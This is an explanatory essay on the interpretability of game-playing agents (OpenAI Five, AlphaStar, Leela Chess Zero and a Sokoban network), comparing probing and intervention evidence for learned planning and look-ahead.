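Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's style mainly through the comments of human players. Like a human team, it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes. But it moved heroes around the map much more often than people do and used powerful abilities that people tend to save for a better moment. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when people would have been cautious, and it seemed to judge the risk well. Berner and colleagues warn that this style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the hand-made reward probably influenced it.

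DeepMind counted the units that AlphaStar's Protoss agents built. The mix changed throughout league training, and the exploiters switched between armies much faster than the main agents did. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that strategies kept developing. Unit counts don't show how an agent used its army, though, and two agents could win with the same units for different reasons.

DeepMind also recorded how often each saved player beat each of the others, in a table called a payoff matrix. The counts of circular trios given earlier come from this table. Whether those counts are high depends on the number of possible trios, which is about 121 million for almost 900 players. About 285 of the players were main agents, judging by how often the program saved them, and they form about 3.8 million trios among themselves.

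| Trios | Possible | Circular | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exploiter | about 117 million | about 3,000,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Main agents only | about 3.8 million | about 200 | 1 in 19,000 |

Exploiters form rock-paper-scissors cycles far more often than main agents, among which newer ones mostly beat older ones. The matrix doesn't show why one player beats another. To find out, someone would have to watch the games or look inside the networks, and Vinyals and colleagues report no study of AlphaStar's activations.

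### What OpenAI Five's memory contains

OpenAI did look inside OpenAI Five. The team attached small extra networks to the LSTM and trained them to predict

- whether the team would win
- how each hero would rank in wealth within its team at the end
- whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, also predicted kills, deaths, future gold and the places a hero would reach.

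For events such as an attack on a building, the extra network learns to output a score that is higher the sooner the event will happen:

score = γᵀ, with γ = 1 − 1/900

T is the number of timesteps until the event. An attack 30 seconds away scores 0.78, one 60 seconds away scores 0.61, and one 90 seconds away scores 0.47. A score of 0.61 could therefore mean either a certain attack 60 seconds away or a 78% chance of one 30 seconds away.

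In the first game against OG, the extra networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in OG's base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Predictions also differed between heroes, and when the networks predicted that one or two heroes would not join an attack, those heroes were busy elsewhere.

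Raiman and colleagues tested the predictions more systematically on 1,000 games of self-play. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the networks predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of predictions that came true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Raiman and colleagues plot both measures over training but don't state the values. Predictions of the team's own attacks were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until version 56,000. They conclude that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

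This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If five heroes are walking towards a tower, a spectator can predict an attack without knowing anything about their plans. It would be useful to train the same extra networks on the raw observations and see how much worse they did, but neither OpenAI paper reports this comparison.

For historical reasons, training the prediction of victory also slightly adjusted the LSTM, so the LSTM may hold some of the information behind that prediction only because the designers trained it to. The team blocked this effect for the predictions of wealth rank and attacks on buildings, so the information those predictions used came from learning to play.

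### Why a successful prediction doesn't show use

Researchers call a small model of this kind a probe. A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the policy uses it. For example, successfully predicting the wealth ranking doesn't show that the network uses the ranking to choose its own actions. OpenAI does use this prediction, but in a hand-written script that decides which heroes buy items for the whole team.

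Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. For each of several probes, the researchers altered the network's activations until the probe's prediction changed, then checked whether the agent did what the probe now predicted.

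| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Agent followed the change, average | Agent followed the change, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked, because the agent avoided some changes that would have ruined the level. The probe predicts the next box fairly well, but changing what it reads hardly affects the agent.

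But a failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network again and found individual parts of its memory that represent the agent's future path. Changing those parts redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changes made using the probe. The probe had also relied on activations that only correlated with the plan.

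OpenAI's two papers report no interventions on OpenAI Five's memory, so they don't establish that the agent acts on what the extra networks predicted.

### Chess concepts and look-ahead

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts, such as king safety. The probes could easily predict many of them from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. These concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's opening play was developing fastest. Human concepts can therefore describe part of what a self-taught program represents, though a probe alone can't show whether the program uses them.

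*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for ideas that people didn't already have. The researchers extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and kept those that were new compared with human games and that another AI program could learn. They turned these into puzzles, which can teach a concept without putting it into words, and tested whether four of the world's best grandmasters could understand and apply them. The search covered only simple concepts, each a weighted sum of a few activations, and explained each plan with a single concept.

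In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a network's computation more directly. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, without the program's usual search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, and anyone can download it.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a piece added or removed. They copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this changed the network's output a lot, its choice of move had depended on information stored at that square.

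The test used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, where

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and p is the probability the network gives to the move. A drop of 1.88 would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

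Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection reduced the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. These results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves in these puzzles. The evidence is weaker for ordinary positions, because the researchers chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead.

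Cruz (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025) found that a chess neural network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It processes more than one line of play, and how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Knowing about this look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict what the network will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the right move but the network's final output was a different one. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, but 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves.

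The researchers then altered the activations so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had earlier got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is good evidence that a preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, although Sandmann and colleagues measured safety with another chess program's formulas and did not find out exactly how the network represents it.

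### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another Sokoban network of the same design. They showed that its activations predict future moves much better than the raw observations, the comparison missing for OpenAI Five. They also watched plans form and changed them to steer the agent. The network built these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

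Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the parameters produce such plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. The network builds a plan in roughly four steps:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
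2. It extends each path by copying the mark to the next square, sometimes with a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Repeatedly erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

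The researchers also used their explanation to change what the network could do. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which allowed the network to solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four networks trained from other random starting points. However, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

### Is size the obstacle?

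| Network | Parameters | Public parameters | Memory between timesteps | Deepest published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | 1.29 million | yes | yes | much of the computation |
| Leela's policy network | 109 million | yes | no | parts of the computation |
| OpenAI Five | 159 million | no | yes | information |
| AlphaStar | 55 million in play | no | yes | behaviour |

AlphaStar uses half as many parameters during play as Leela's network, yet much less is known about how it works. Researchers have also traced mechanisms in language models such as Google's Gemma 2-2B, which has over two billion parameters. So outsiders can't study OpenAI Five and AlphaStar because they don't have the networks' parameters, not because the networks are too large.

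A larger network would probably be harder to explain completely. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, whereas OpenAI Five's LSTM has 4,096 units. The researchers also point out that studies of language models explain simpler mechanisms than the Sokoban network's, or explain the model's behaviour only on particular prompts.

Researchers have been able to study the Sokoban network even though it has memory. But that memory is laid out like the board, so they can look up what it stores about a particular square. Leela's network also keeps separate activations for each square. OpenAI Five combines everything into one long list before its LSTM, which makes it much harder to know where to look for a particular piece of information. AlphaStar might be easier to study before the LSTM stage, because it keeps separate descriptions of units and a map until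 its own LSTM combines them.

Hand-built inputs have known meanings, so a researcher could lower one hero's health, rerun the network and see what changes. But a researcher probing the network might also find information that the designers supplied. For instance, OpenAI Five receives a signal that the monster Roshan is definitely dead, so finding this fact in its memory wouldn't show that the agent had inferred it.

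Another difficulty is deciding which action is right. Jenner and colleagues could use thousands of chess puzzles with one winning line. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have no obvious equivalent, because many actions may be almost equally good.

### Would the training code explain the behaviour?

Full training code would help people rerun the training, but it wouldn't explain what the agents learned. People can read PPO's one-line central formula and OpenAI's published list of rewards, but OpenAI Five's behaviour depends on parameters that changed about seven million times in response to games.

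Leela's network shows that even the training target can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. Sandmann and colleagues took the puzzles the network got wrong and ran the search that generates its training targets on them. The search gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, but the network still preferred another move.

The Sokoban agent often walks in circles, especially at the start of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its plan changes 60% faster while it does this, and concluded that circling gives it time to compute a better plan.

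In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent tends to choose shorter paths because they take less time to connect a box to a target inside the network. The path channels don't represent length at all, although the same penalty might suggest that the network compares the lengths of possible paths. By exploiting this reliance on connection time, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths.
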